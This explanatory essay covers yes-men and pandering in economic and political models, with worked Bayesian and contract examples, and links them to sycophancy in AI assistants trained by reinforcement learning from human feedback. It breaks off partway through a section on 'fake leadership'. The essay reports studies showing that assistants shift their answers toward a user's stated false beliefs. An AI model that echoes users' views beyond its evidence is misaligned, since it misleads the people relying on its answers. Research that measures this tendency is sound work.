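# Yes-men and pandering: why people and AI assistants tell evaluators what they already believe

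## Why a report may repeat what its judge already believes

Economists use the term "yes man" for a subordinate who tells a superior what the superior already thinks. Political scientists call it pandering when an official does much the same with voters. In both cases, an agent has useful information, and an evaluator who has less of it decides the agent's reward. The agent can gain by reporting what the evaluator already believes, even when the agent's own evidence supports a different conclusion. Developers train AI assistants partly on people's judgements of their answers, and the assistants show a similar tendency, known as sycophancy.

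An analyst works at a company that plans to launch a product next spring. Her manager is fairly sure the launch will succeed and has told everyone so. She has spent two weeks on the sales figures from a trial run, and they look bad. The manager will grade her year's work in December, months before anyone knows how the product sells. If she reports what the figures show, he may decide that she has caught a problem he missed, or that she is careless with numbers. He has no time to redo her analysis, so he will judge it largely by his own opinion, which it contradicts.

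Economists call this subjective evaluation, meaning that reward depends on the evaluator's opinion because no objective measure of performance is available. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) models a simple case in which a firm hires a worker but can observe neither the worker's effort nor the project's performance. The firm and the worker each get only a private impression of how the project went, and the contract has to rely on those impressions. The analyst's manager could reward her for being right if he were able to wait for the spring sales, but he grades her in December, when agreeing with him may count for more.

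### What the analyst ought to believe

The manager's prior is his belief before he reads the report, say a 70% chance of success. The analyst's trial figures are a signal, which means imperfect private evidence about the truth. Suppose the figures are good for 80% of future successes and bad for 80% of future failures.

Out of 100 such launches, 70 will succeed and 30 will fail. Bad trial figures will turn up for 14 of the successes and 24 of the failures, or 38 launches in all. Someone who starts out 70% confident of success and then sees bad figures should therefore lower that confidence to 14/38, or about 37%.

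The arithmetic is Bayes' rule. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, a method for measuring sycophancy in language models, set out its parts: a prior belief, the likelihood of the evidence in each possible state of the world, and the posterior belief that results. For the analyst's case it reads

P(success | bad figures) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37.

The same calculation is easier with odds. The prior odds of success are 7 to 3. Bad figures are four times as likely before a failure as before a success, so seeing them multiplies the odds by 1/4. That gives 7 to 12, or a 37% chance of success, as before.

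The reliability of the figures matters as much as their direction. If trial figures were right only 60% of the time, the same unfavourable figures would leave the chance of success at 61%, and an honest analyst would still write that the launch will probably go well. For a yes-or-no question like this one, a contrary signal overturns the prior only if its accuracy is higher than p, the prior probability that the favoured answer is right. An analyst with weak evidence can therefore honestly side with her manager.

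### Agreeing and conforming

A manager who reads a report close to his own opinion cannot tell from the report alone why the two agree. There are at least three possible reasons.

The analyst may have learned from her manager. Say she started at 50-50 and her figures took her down to 20%. She then hears that he also started at 50-50, but moved to 70% after talking to retailers she has never met. What he heard must therefore favor success by 7 to 3. If his evidence is independent of hers, combining it with her own odds of 1 to 4 gives 7 to 12. Her estimate rises from 20% to 37%, closer to his, and she would give the same number if he were never going to see it. Atwell and colleagues say that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of a patient who changes their mind on hearing a doctor's diagnosis, which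 nobody would call sycophancy.

Or the two may have read the same market survey, so that both say 70% without either adjusting to the other. If she treats his 70% as new evidence on top of her own, she counts the survey twice and arrives at 84%, which is too high. She could make the same mistake about evidence with a colleague who has no say over her pay.

An agent conforms when it reports something closer to the evaluator's opinion than its evidence warrants. If everything the analyst knows, including the evaluator's opinion, supports 37%, she conforms whether she writes 60% or 45%. Botas and colleagues describe an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fall through but tells a convinced boss that it might not work out but there is still hope. The employee has moved only part of the way towards the boss's view, so a test that counted only outright endorsements would miss this. Pandering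 is the corresponding fault in a choice or recommendation, where the agent picks what the evaluator's prior favours although the agent's own evidence favours something else. An analyst who recommends the launch at 37% is pandering, at least if a failure costs about as much as a success earns.

To tell which of these is happening, we need to know what the agent would have reported if agreement had brought no reward. In *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012) had laboratory "workers" state opinions on artistic tastes and policy issues, learn what their "manager" thought, and then revise their statements if they liked. In one version the manager decided who got the higher payoff, and in another chance did. Any conformity under random payoffs reflects a taste for agreeing, and the additional conformity when the manager decides measures how much workers conform to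 win the reward.

Atwell and colleagues ask a language model for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion stated as the user's own. If the model's answer shifts more for the user's opinion than for the third party's, they attribute the difference to sycophancy. This is a sensible control, but it assumes that the user deserves no more belief than the third party, and sometimes the user does know more.

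In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) separated the user's two usual roles, as the source of a claim and the audience for the answer. They gave four recent models factual questions along with a user's false belief. In one condition the user would see the answer, and in the other only an independent grader would. The models' answers shifted towards the false belief by a similar amount in both conditions. The models also followed false claims from other sources, and did so more often when the source looked more reliable. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is a failure of updating, in which models give a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves.

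That is evidence against the idea that an assistant works out, answer by answer, whom it has to please. But it doesn't rule out approval as a cause, because an assistant that learned the overweighting while developers trained it on approval could well keep it when no user is looking.

### Three motives, and why seeing through them may not help

Economic and political models isolate three reasons why an agent might conform.

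- Pay may depend on matching an opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studies this motive in workers under subjective evaluation.
- The agent may want to look competent, since an evaluator who thinks one answer is probably right will tend to read the other as poor judgement. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts studied this in elected executives in 2001, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) boiled their result down to "When in doubt, do the popular thing."
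- The agent may want to look like-minded, because an evaluator can also read disagreement as a sign of different aims. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, study this in officials who face re-election.

In an office, these three reasons usually occur together, but they can also occur separately. A consultant on a flat fee earns nothing extra for matching the client's view but may still want to be hired again. A manager can wonder whose side an analyst is on without doubting the analyst's ability.

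Economists use the idea of an equilibrium to answer the objection that a sensible manager would notice the pandering and stop rewarding agreement. In an equilibrium, each party does its best given what the others do, and everyone's beliefs fit the behaviour. Suppose the manager takes reports at face value and gives better grades to analysts who agree with him. The analysts notice and start to echo him. This is not an equilibrium, because he still believes the reports contain their evidence when they no longer do.

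Suppose instead that the manager knows the reports only repeat what he already believes. He learns nothing from them and launches based on his prior. If a report of bad figures did arrive, he would attribute it to carelessness, so no analyst has a reason to send one. This is a bad equilibrium, because the evidence is wasted even though nobody is fooled. Over the 100 launches, honest reports would have stopped 24 of the 30 failures, but also 14 successes. With reports that repeat his belief, all 100 go ahead. The outcome depends heavily on how the manager would interpret a warning he never expects to get, and on whether the launch results might arrive before the analysts are graded.

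### How developers train an assistant on approval

An AI assistant begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then on people's approval. The usual method for this last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

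1. Raters, often crowd-workers, read several answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The records of these choices are the preference data.
2. The developer fits a second model to the preference data. This reward model (Sharma and colleagues say "preference model") gives any answer a score, and the developer commonly sets it up so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts which one a rater would pick.
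3. The assistant answers a great many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Raters never see most of the answers in the last step, because the reward model scores them instead. It will tend to give high scores to whatever the raters tended to like, for good reasons or bad, and Sharma and colleagues found some lean towards answers that match a user's views. Some developers also use preference judgements from another AI system.

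Like the manager in December, the rater has an answer to judge, an opinion of her own, and often no way to learn the truth before the verdict is due. The flatterers differ more than the judges do. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that human flatterers act deliberately and for their own benefit, whereas AI flattery emerges from training data and objectives and requires no intention. The analyst considers her grade before she writes, but an assistant can develop the same habit simply because training made agreeable answers more frequent.

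Definitions of sycophancy vary in breadth. Sharma and colleagues use the word for seeking human approval in unwanted ways, and Du and colleagues include the uncritical validation of feelings. The economic models apply to a narrower form, an assistant's tendency to endorse a user's view beyond what the evidence supports. This definition requires no claim about motives or other inner states. When Atwell and colleagues write of an AI model's "beliefs", they mean the probabilities it states when asked.

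### What each kind of evidence can establish

An economic model proves that a conclusion follows from assumptions, so changing the assumptions may reverse the result. A model can show that conforming benefits an intelligent, self-interested employee and when it stops doing so, but not how many employees conform. Prendergast argued that incentive pay gives workers a reason to distort what they know. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that under an optimally designed contract the worker will both make the effort and report truthfully. Finding out whether a given firm produces yes men therefore requires looking at the contracts it can and does use.

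In a laboratory the experimenter knows the truth, sets the rewards and can change one thing at a time, so a difference in behaviour has a known cause. Experiments also show how closely real people follow the equilibrium. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), a manager chose among three projects, and only the worker knew which of four possible situations they were in. Workers almost always told the truth in the three situations where both wanted the same project, and distorted it in the fourth, where they could gain by misleading the manager. Overall their messages carried more information than the simplest equilibria predict, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of trusting managers may be enough to keep communication worthwhile. The workers had no opinion of the manager's to echo, so this isn't a test of yes-men,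 but it does suggest that people will follow an equilibrium only in part. It's unclear how far laboratory results carry over to a career, where the stakes are larger and the parties know each other.

Researchers can also run something close to a laboratory experiment on AI assistants by training copies of one model on different rewards and comparing them. Observation is weaker evidence about causes. Preference data show which answer a rater chose but not why, because the answer that agreed with the user may also have been warmer or clearer. Tests on released assistants show how much they defer to users today. But full training procedures differ between assistants, as Sharma and colleagues note, and outsiders rarely know them in detail. Strong deference in a released assistant could therefore come from training on approval, from the text the model first learned from, or from a general tendency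 to accept whatever the prompt contains as true.

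## Prendergast's model: an employee paid by a manager's opinion

Suppose the analyst's next job is to estimate how many weeks late the launch will be. Her manager has a rough idea of his own, and he will again grade her in December, before anyone knows the answer. A vain manager might give her a higher grade for agreeing with him. Prendergast showed that a firm may end up rewarding agreement even if the manager isn't vain, because it needs some way to make her work.

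The economist Robin Hanson restates the core of the model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The core has five parts, given here in slightly different notation.

1. There is a number that nobody knows, here the weeks of delay.
2. The manager has a noisy opinion about it, m.
3. The worker can gather evidence, w. The harder she works, the more accurate w becomes, but the manager can't see how hard she works.
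4. She also has some idea of what the manager thinks. This glimpse, s, equals m plus some error.
5. She reports a number, and her pay is higher the closer that number is to m.

The manager has little choice about the fifth part, perverse as it looks. If nobody will learn anything more about the delay before he sets her pay, he can check her report only against m. That is a fair check on effort as long as she doesn't know m. Careful work brings w closer to the truth, and his opinion is scattered around the truth as well, so careful reports will on average land closer to m than careless ones. But the glimpse gives her a second way to get close to m, without doing any work on the launch. She conforms only for the pay, not for reputation, which is what motivates the officials in Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's model.

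### A simplified example

The numbers below are an illustration and not Prendergast's own. Before looking at any evidence, neither party has the faintest idea how long the delay will be (a "diffuse" prior). All errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve. The error variance, which is the average squared error, is 1 for w and 4 for m, so the analyst's evidence is typically off by about a week and the manager's opinion by about two. Her glimpse has an error variance of 1 around m. If r is her report, her pay is

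pay = A − b(r − m)²

where A is a fixed sum and b is the penalty for each squared week of mismatch.

With a squared penalty, her best report is her best guess of m. She has two clues to it. The glimpse misses m with a variance of 1. Her own evidence is a clue as well, since both w and m are scattered around the true delay, and the gap between them has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. The best way to combine these clues is to weight each by one over its variance. Here that means weights in the ratio 1 to 1/5, so

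r = (5/6)s + (1/6)w.

An honest estimate of the delay combines the same two clues but reverses the weights, putting 5/6 on w and 1/6 on s. As a measure of the delay, w has an error variance of only 1, while s has an error variance of 5 because it contains the manager's error as well as the error in the employee's glimpse.

Suppose the employee's evidence points to 10 weeks, and she gathers that her manager expects about 4. Her honest estimate would be 9 weeks, but she reports 5. If she had ignored her evidence and repeated what she took to be his view, she would have reported 4. She uses her evidence mostly to guess what he will end up thinking.

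What can the manager do with a report like that? Suppose he understands exactly how she arrived at it. He knows m, so he can work backwards and calculate 6r − 5m, which equals her evidence plus five times the error in her glimpse. That second part ruins it. The recovered number has an error variance of 1 + 25 = 26, and when he combines it with his own opinion his final error variance is

1 / (1/26 + 1/4) ≈ 3.47.

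If she had told him w, it would have been 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. With no analyst, it would have been 4. He gets one sixth of the improvement her evidence could have given him.

A more trusting manager does no worse. Suppose m is exactly 4 and the employee reports 5. A manager who takes her report for honest evidence gives it a weight of 0.8 and estimates 4.8 weeks. A shrewd manager works backwards from her report to 10, but gives that figure a weight of only about 0.13 because he knows how unreliable it is, and also estimates 4.8. The two estimates match whatever the three variances are. The managers differ only in how sure they are, since the trusting one believes the error variance of his estimate is 0.8. An honest report of 10 would have led either of them to estimate 8.8.

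### What the glimpse does to effort

The firm tied her pay to m to make her work, but the glimpse of m weakens that incentive too. Suppose her evidence has an error variance of 2 with little effort and 1 with hard work. Without the glimpse, she reports w, and hard work lowers the expected squared mismatch from 6 to 5, a gain of 1. With the glimpse, the expected squared mismatch is the variance left in her guess of m after she uses both clues. Hard work lowers it only from 6/7 to 5/6, a gain of about 0.024.

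To restore the original reward for effort, the firm would have to make the penalty b 42 times as large. In principle it could, and she would work. But her report would still put 5/6 of its weight on the glimpse, because the weights depend on the accuracy of her two clues and not directly on b. Her extra work would therefore help the manager only a little, lowering his final error variance from 3.62 to 3.47. With honest reports, the same work would lower it from 1.33 to 0.8.

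Hanson's version on Overcoming Bias also lets the employee work to learn the manager's opinion. In the example, if both clues start with an error variance of 1, halving the error variance of her glimpse of his opinion reduces the expected mismatch 25 times as much as halving that of her evidence, so she has good reason to spend the afternoon with the manager's assistant instead of the suppliers. Hanson calls such efforts a waste for the manager. In this example they also raise his final error variance from 3.47 to 3.71, because the better she knows his opinion, the less of her own evidence reaches him.

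An obvious remedy is for the manager to hide his opinion until the employee has reported. Hanson draws this conclusion and adds that, if teamwork had no benefits, the manager should also keep employees from comparing estimates. How much hiding his opinion helps depends on how well the manager does it.

| Error variance of her glimpse of m | Weight on the glimpse in her report | Manager's final error variance | Her gain from hard work (fall in expected mismatch) |
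|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (he announces m) | 1 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 3.47 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.40 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| No glimpse | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the example, the manager loses nothing by hiding his opinion, because he can combine it with the employee's evidence afterwards. In an office, hiding it may deprive her of useful guidance, such as which supplier to ring first. People who have worked for someone for years can also usually guess what he thinks, and people who consult an AI assistant often reveal their opinion in the question. But even if the employee can guess the manager's opinion to within about five weeks (a variance of 25), he still gets most of the benefit of complete secrecy.

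### Weak pay and decisions at the top

If the manager can't hide his opinion, the firm has to choose between effort and honesty. Prendergast concludes that it may do best to give up incentive pay, so that workers keep their reason to be honest.

The example shows why this can be worthwhile. If b is zero, the analyst has no reason to echo the manager, but also no reason to work hard. If she does the minimum, so that her evidence has an error variance of 2, and reports it truthfully, the manager's estimate has an error variance of 1.33. With a hard-working yes-man, it is 3.47. Flat pay would give him a better estimate as long as the error variance of her evidence was below 26, far above the 2 assumed here. The argument assumes that she tells the truth even though, under flat pay, she neither gains nor loses by doing so.

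Economists already had a standard explanation for weak incentive pay, which is that workers dislike risk. If luck affects measured performance, a worker will demand extra money to accept variable pay. A risk-neutral worker cares only about average pay, so one would expect the firm to use strong incentives. In Prendergast's model, the inefficiency remains even then, because it comes from distorted information. A firm may therefore have weak incentives even if its workers don't mind risk.

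Flat pay is weak evidence of yes-men, because other problems can also lead firms to adopt it. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) describes a firm whose supervisor has favourites. The firm responds by making pay less sensitive to performance, again even when workers are risk-neutral. It may also hand out rewards by bureaucratic rule or attach wages to jobs. It could instead check the supervisor's decisions directly, but Prendergast and Topel warn that this can itself create yes-men. There are also simpler reasons to be wary of performance pay. The economists MacLeod and Tan point to the dysfunctional schemes that Kerr described in 1975, and to the advice against performance pay that Milkovich and Wigdor gave the US federal government in 1991.

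Prendergast also expects decisions to be more centralised when employees want to conform. In the example, an honest analyst lowers the manager's error variance by 3.2 and a conforming one by about 0.53. The manager has to pay her a salary and spend time consulting her. If he values that expense as equal to a reduction between those two figures, he will consult an honest analyst but decide alone if he expects a yes-man. Even when he consults a yes-man, he gives his own opinion a weight of 0.87 in the final estimate, compared with 0.2 with an honest analyst.

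Some evidence suggests that weak incentives and central control go together. *The Economics of Wild Goose Chases* (2012) reports consistent findings that firms are less likely to offer formal incentives where they rely on supervisors' authority than where employees control their own activities. But its explanation assumes that superiors know more than workers do about the workers' productivity. The pattern therefore fits Prendergast's theory but gives little reason to prefer it over other explanations.

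Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that markets deal with the problem because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. He argues that the real trouble is in governments, which face little or no such pressure. He has a point about bosses who just enjoy flattery, since a rival firm could do without them. His objection is weaker against Prendergast's model, where the firm is already doing the best it can and its rivals also need effort from their analysts. Market results also reflect the performance of the whole firm, often years later, so the manager can't use them in December to tell whether one report about one launch was honest.

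### Can a better contract secure both?

In the example, the analyst reports a single number and the firm pays her according to how close it is to m. A more serious objection comes from Ewerhart and Schmitz, who claim that well-designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, remove the trade-off and achieve the "first best", the result the firm would get if no effort or information were hidden from it.

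A simple contract for the example illustrates how this could work, though it isn't a copy of theirs. The analyst reports two numbers, her evidence and her glimpse of the manager's opinion. The firm combines them with the formula she would have used, putting a weight of 1/6 on the first and 5/6 on the second, and pays her according to how close the result comes to m. If she truthfully reports 10 and 4, the formula gives 5. That is her best guess of m, so she can't expect to earn more by lying. The manager then uses her evidence, the 10, for his decision, even though she is paid for predicting his opinion.

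So effort and honesty are compatible in principle, but the firm has to know how accurate each clue is. If it wrongly believed that her glimpse had an error variance of 5, its formula would average the two numbers. Honest reports of 10 and 4 would then give 7, and she would do better to misreport one of them so that the average came to 5. The manager also has to commit to m before he reads her report, and to state it truthfully. Only he knows what he thought, and if she loses pay for every mismatch, he can save the firm money by claiming to have thought something else.

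The penalties also have to be large. If she dislikes hard work as much as losing $100, a penalty of $100 per squared week is enough to make the work worthwhile without a glimpse, but the glimpse raises the penalty needed to $4,200. She would then lose $4,200 for missing his opinion by a single week. A rich, risk-neutral analyst would accept this in exchange for a higher fixed sum, but probably few real analysts would.

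Under this contract, the employee never earns more by being honest than by lying. She would earn exactly as much by entering 5 and 5, which would also please a manager who likes to hear that the evidence supports him. Any small advantage from agreeing, such as a better chance of promotion, would be enough to make her a yes-man again. Ewerhart and Schmitz's result means that Prendergast's trade-off isn't inevitable, but the trade-off can still return wherever firms have to use rough contracts, as they usually do in annual reviews.

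### Rivals, colleagues and committees

Firms often reward good judgement with promotion, so employees have to look better than their colleagues. In *Yes Men in Tournaments* (2013), Nyman and Cummins study employees who collect private information, use it to make an investment decision, and compete for a prize that depends on their ranking. Competition can lead them to make decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions. In a 2007 version of the paper, they say this danger arises when the supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little further information arrives.

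It is easy to add later information to the worked example. Let f, the feedback probability, be the chance that the manager learns the true delay before he sets her pay, and suppose that in this case he pays her for closeness to the truth. Her best report is then a mixture of her honest estimate and her best guess of m:

r = 9f + 5(1 − f).

She reports 7 weeks when the chance of feedback is 50% and 5.4 weeks when it is 10%, so an occasional check does little to make her report more honest here.

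Nyman and Cummins find that in a tournament, the threat of yes-men may lead the firm to cut incentives and effort to zero, as in Prendergast's case for flat pay, or to raise them beyond the efficient level. The second outcome probably occurs because a bigger prize makes employees collect better evidence, and an employee with very good evidence has more to gain by trusting it. The effect is small in the worked example, where a penalty large enough to make the analyst work hard lowers the weight on her glimpse only from 6/7 to 5/6, and raising the penalty further changes nothing. A firm with strong incentives may therefore still have yes-men.

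Nyman and Cummins also find that individual contracts ease the problem compared with a tournament, and that it helps if the rivals' uncertainty is more closely correlated. The 2007 version therefore suggests running tournaments among employees with similar tasks. It also suggests evaluation by a committee, so that no single supervisor's prior counts for much. To see how much a committee might help in the worked example, suppose four managers have independent opinions, each with an error variance of 4, and the firm compares the analyst's report with their average. She still has a glimpse of only one manager's opinion. Her best guess is 5 for that opinion and 9 for each of the others, so she reports the average, 8. The committee helps much less if the managers have talked to each other, because she can then infer the others' opinions from the one she glimpsed.

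A firm with several analysts can also compare their reports with one another, as Hanson mentions on Overcoming Bias. Suppose there are two, each with her own evidence and her own glimpse of m, and each is paid more the closer her report is to the other's. If the first expected the second to report w, she would report her honest estimate of 9. But the second also uses her glimpse, and the first has to allow for that. In the equilibrium where both use the same weights, each puts half the weight on her evidence and half on her glimpse, and the first reports 7. So the manager's opinion still affects reports that nobody will compare with it, because both analysts know something about it. The problem is worse if the two can talk beforehand, since they can agree on any number and ignore the evidence.

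### Why do bosses announce their opinions?

If this is right, a manager who wants good work should keep his opinion to himself. Hanson's main complaint on Overcoming Bias is that most bosses of yes-men instead make their views plain and encourage their subordinates to talk to each other. In the model, a boss who announces m before the work starts can't encourage any effort, because the analyst can simply report m without doing the work.

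Hanson offers two explanations. Bosses may need to display dominance and show that they have their subordinates' full cooperation. Or the manager's own superior may judge him the way he judges the analyst, by comparing his opinion with other people's, including his staff's. A manager whose staff all disagree with him looks foolish, so he makes sure they know what he thinks. Demanding agreement too openly would also make him look incompetent, so he claims to want independent views while quietly suppressing dissent. His superior could probably find out, but may have hired him and has other people to impress. Hanson extends this argument up to the chief executive, who has to keep up appearances for investors, customers and suppliers.

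The explanation about bosses of bosses applies Prendergast's mechanism one level up, since the manager is now an agent whose reward depends on agreement. It is plausible, but Hanson gives no data on how often bosses announce their opinions or why. One reader replied that disagreeing with management was more fashionable where he had worked, and he suspected that engineers like to look cleverer than their bosses. This makes sense in Kim and Ryu's model in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, where a person may disobey an instruction to make others believe that he is able.

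Bosses may also simply like agreement. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos model a firm in which the manager has favourites and a worker conforms to the manager's opinions to win his favour. Such a manager has good reason to make his opinions known.

When pay is flat and workers are honest, a manager can announce his opinion without harm, because workers can treat it as more evidence and give it the weight it deserves. It is puzzling that a boss would both announce his opinion and reward agreement with it, since nobody then has a reason to find out anything. If Hanson is right about bosses of bosses, this habit should be rarer among managers whose own pay depends on measured results than among those whose superiors grade them by impression.

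## Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts: officials who want to look competent

Voters decide whether an elected official keeps his job, though no contract ties his pay to what they think. In 2001, Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts showed that some officials will pander even if they want the same results as voters and voters care only about competence.

One of their cases is Earl Warren, the governor of California who later became Chief Justice of the United States. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Warren denounced a plan to make University of California faculty sign loyalty oaths. Seven months later, during a difficult re-election campaign in 1950, he proposed a law requiring an oath from every state employee. Polls showed that a frightened public favoured such laws. Shotts says Warren's later writings show he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably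 achieve little. This looks like pandering, but the motive is less clear. Warren may have wanted voters to think him competent, or to reassure them that he shared their hostility to communism, which is closer to the motive that Maskin and Tirole study.

### Two policies and an election

Suppose a mayor has to protect a town from floods by either building a wall or dredging the river. Residents think the wall is probably the right choice, so it is the popular action, and p is the probability that they are right.

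The mayor has a private signal about which policy will work. Some officials are experts whose signals are always right. The others are weaker, and their signals are right with probability q. In the model, q is higher than p, so even a weaker official would do best for the town by following his signal. Voters see which policy the mayor chooses, but they don't see his signal or know which type he is. With probability f, a big storm tests the policy before the election and shows everyone whether he was right. Voters then choose between him and a challenger, who is an expert with probability g. They prefer whoever is more likely to be an expert.

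Devdariani and Hirsch (2022) restate the model in *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability* before extending it. In their version, a politician gets a payoff of 1 for each term in which he holds office and makes the right choice, and 0 otherwise. He therefore shares the voters' policy goals, but only while he is in office. He multiplies the next term's payoff by δ, a number between 0 and 1.

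An expert never panders, because he would give up a certain payoff of 1 now for at most δ later. A weaker official faces no conflict when his signal favours the popular policy, so only one whose signal favours the unpopular policy might pander. Devdariani and Hirsch give two conditions that must both hold for him to pander when voters learn nothing before the election.

- The race is close enough for his choice to matter. This means that g lies between the voters' estimate of his chance of being an expert after the unpopular choice and their estimate after the popular one, when they expect all officials to follow their signals.
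- Another term is worth more to him than the accuracy he gives up now. In symbols, δq > P(unpopular policy is right | his signal) − P(popular policy is right | his signal).

The second condition sets an upper limit on q, since an official with very good evidence gives up a lot by ignoring it. But if p is 0.7 and δ is 0.9, the limit is about 0.97, so even an official who is right 95% of the time would pander in a close enough race.

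### Why the popular choice improves a reputation

Suppose 100 of 200 mayors are experts and the other 100 are weaker officials who are right 75% of the time. The wall is the right choice 70% of the time, and every mayor follows his signal.

The experts build the wall in 70 towns and dredge in 30. The weaker mayors build the wall in 60 towns on average, correctly in 52.5 and mistakenly in 7.5, and dredge in the other 40. So experts make up 70 of the 130 mayors who build the wall, or 54%, compared with 30 of the 70 who dredge, or 43%.

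An expert chooses the wall exactly as often as the wall is right, while a weaker official's mistakes push his choices closer to an even split between the two policies. Weaker officials therefore choose the unpopular policy slightly more often than experts do, which gives voters a good reason to think better of a mayor who agrees with them.

The effect depends on weaker officials having evidence of their own and acting on it. In a related model from *Challenger entry and electoral accountability* (Morrier, 2025), weaker officials know only what the public knows. If they chose honestly, they would always pick the policy the public thinks is more likely to be right, so anyone who picked the other one would have to be an expert. This gives an official who wants to look able a reason to defy public opinion. Whether a wish to look competent leads people to agree or disagree with evaluators therefore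 depends on what evaluators believe a less able person would do.

A weaker mayor whose signal favours dredging should think that dredging is right with a probability of 0.56, because on average 22.5 of the 40 weaker mayors in this position are right. If no storm comes, his reputation will be 0.43 if he chose dredging and 0.54 if he chose the wall. If a storm comes and shows that he was right, his reputation rises to 0.57, because 100 experts and 75 weaker mayors would have been right. If it shows that he was wrong, his reputation falls to zero, since experts are never wrong.

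Suppose he wants his expected reputation to be as high as possible. Then he compares

- dredging: f × 0.56 × 0.57 + (1 − f) × 0.43
- the wall: f × 0.44 × 0.57 + (1 − f) × 0.54.

He does better by dredging only if f is above about 0.61. If the chance of a storm is 50%, he would build the wall, though he thinks it is probably the wrong choice.

Below 0.61, the weaker mayors can't all follow their signals in equilibrium, but they don't all pander either, because the more often they choose the wall, the less voters can infer about ability from that choice. If there is no chance of a storm, they build the wall 25% of the time when their signal favours dredging. At that rate they build it in 70 towns out of 100, as often as the experts do, and voters can learn nothing about a mayor from his choice. If the chance of a storm is 43%, the rate of pandering falls to about 10%.

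Pandering does little direct harm in this example. It lowers the weaker mayors' accuracy from 75% to 73.75%, or about one extra mistake per 100 decisions, because a mayor who is 56% sure of one policy loses little accuracy by choosing the other. The harm per decision would be greater if the mayors had better evidence.

### Close races and lopsided ones

The expected reputation used above simplifies the paper's election rule. In an election, a small improvement in reputation matters only if it moves the mayor past the challenger, in which case it wins him the office.

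If the challenger has a 0.40 chance of being an expert and no storm comes, the mayor wins with either policy, because both 0.43 and 0.54 are higher. If the challenger's chance is 0.60, the mayor loses with either. In both races a weaker mayor follows his signal, since pandering can't change the result. He panders only if the challenger's chance is between 0.43 and 0.54. With no feedback, weaker mayors pander on 8% of contrary signals against a challenger at 0.45, on 25% against one at 0.50, and on 12% against one at 0.52.

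Devdariani and Hirsch show how voters respond to this. If the mayor starts ahead in a race of this kind, voters always re-elect him after the popular choice and sometimes after the unpopular one. With δ at 0.9, they re-elect him after the unpopular choice about 81% of the time, just often enough to keep additional weaker mayors from pandering. If he starts behind, they never re-elect him after the unpopular choice and do so only about 19% of the time after the popular one.

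*Political Machinations* (Chipman, 2016) reports an interview in which Shotts draws a practical lesson from this. A politician who is far ahead can safely ignore public opinion, and one who is far behind may prefer an unpopular policy that serves voters, in the hope that they change their minds. He worries instead about tight races.

The election rule also raises the amount of feedback needed to make a mayor honest. In a close race, voters keep a mayor who built the wall unless a storm proves him wrong, but keep one who dredged only if a storm proves him right. Shotts and Scott Ashworth call this an "asymmetric burden of proof". The weaker mayor who favours dredging wins with probability 0.56f if he follows his signal and 1 − 0.56f if he panders. If he cares only about staying in office, he follows his signal only if f is above 0.89. If he also cares about being right this term, as in Devdariani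 and Hirsch's payoffs with δ at 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.72.

### Feedback that is late or wrong

The further away an election is, the more likely it is that feedback will arrive before it. Suppose the chance of a big storm is 25% each year. If a mayor makes his choice four years before the election, there is a 68% chance that a storm will test it in time, which is enough to keep him honest if he maximises his expected reputation. With three years left, the chance falls to 58%, which is not enough.

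Chipman reports the same reasoning from Shotts. New leaders have an electoral reason not to pander, because the public has time to see that an unpopular policy was good. This reason disappears as the election approaches. Shotts suggests this may be why politicians become less favourable to free trade during campaigns, since voters tend to dislike it and economists tend to like it. This is plausible, though campaigns also bring pressure from donors and unions, which the model leaves out. Canes-Wrone and Shotts later studied timing more systematically, using presidents' budget proposals.

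News reports can be wrong about which policy was right, unlike the storm in the example. In work that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, Ashworth and Shotts add media that are unbiased but make mistakes. The media usually reduce pandering. But an official considering a good, unpopular policy may fear that commentators will wrongly condemn it and he will lose the election, so he may choose the popular one instead. Timid media can help in this case, because if commentators criticise an official only when they have overwhelming evidence against him, he can choose the unpopular policy without worrying about a mistaken attack.

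Voters may also judge a policy by how well off they feel, which depends on much besides the policy. Devdariani's doctoral thesis, *Agency Problems in Political Science* (2022), gives the example of Georgia's currency, which began to fall sharply against the dollar in late 2014. Many Georgians earned local currency but owed money in dollars. They turned against the government, which could do very little about the exchange rate.

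In Devdariani's version of the model, the official sees such a shock coming, and voters can't separate its effect from that of his policy. He panders only if the shock is medium-sized and his evidence is poor enough. A very large shock settles the election whatever he chooses, and with a small one voters can judge fairly well from their own experience whether his policy worked, so in both cases he follows his signal. If a medium-sized shock is bad, only the popular policy gives him a chance of re-election. If it is good, the popular policy protects him against his own mistakes, because voters may re-elect him even if that policy fails.

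### Fake leadership

In the example so far, a storm has been equally likely to test either policy. Suppose instead that people learn within a year whether dredging works, but don't learn whether the wall works until long after the election.

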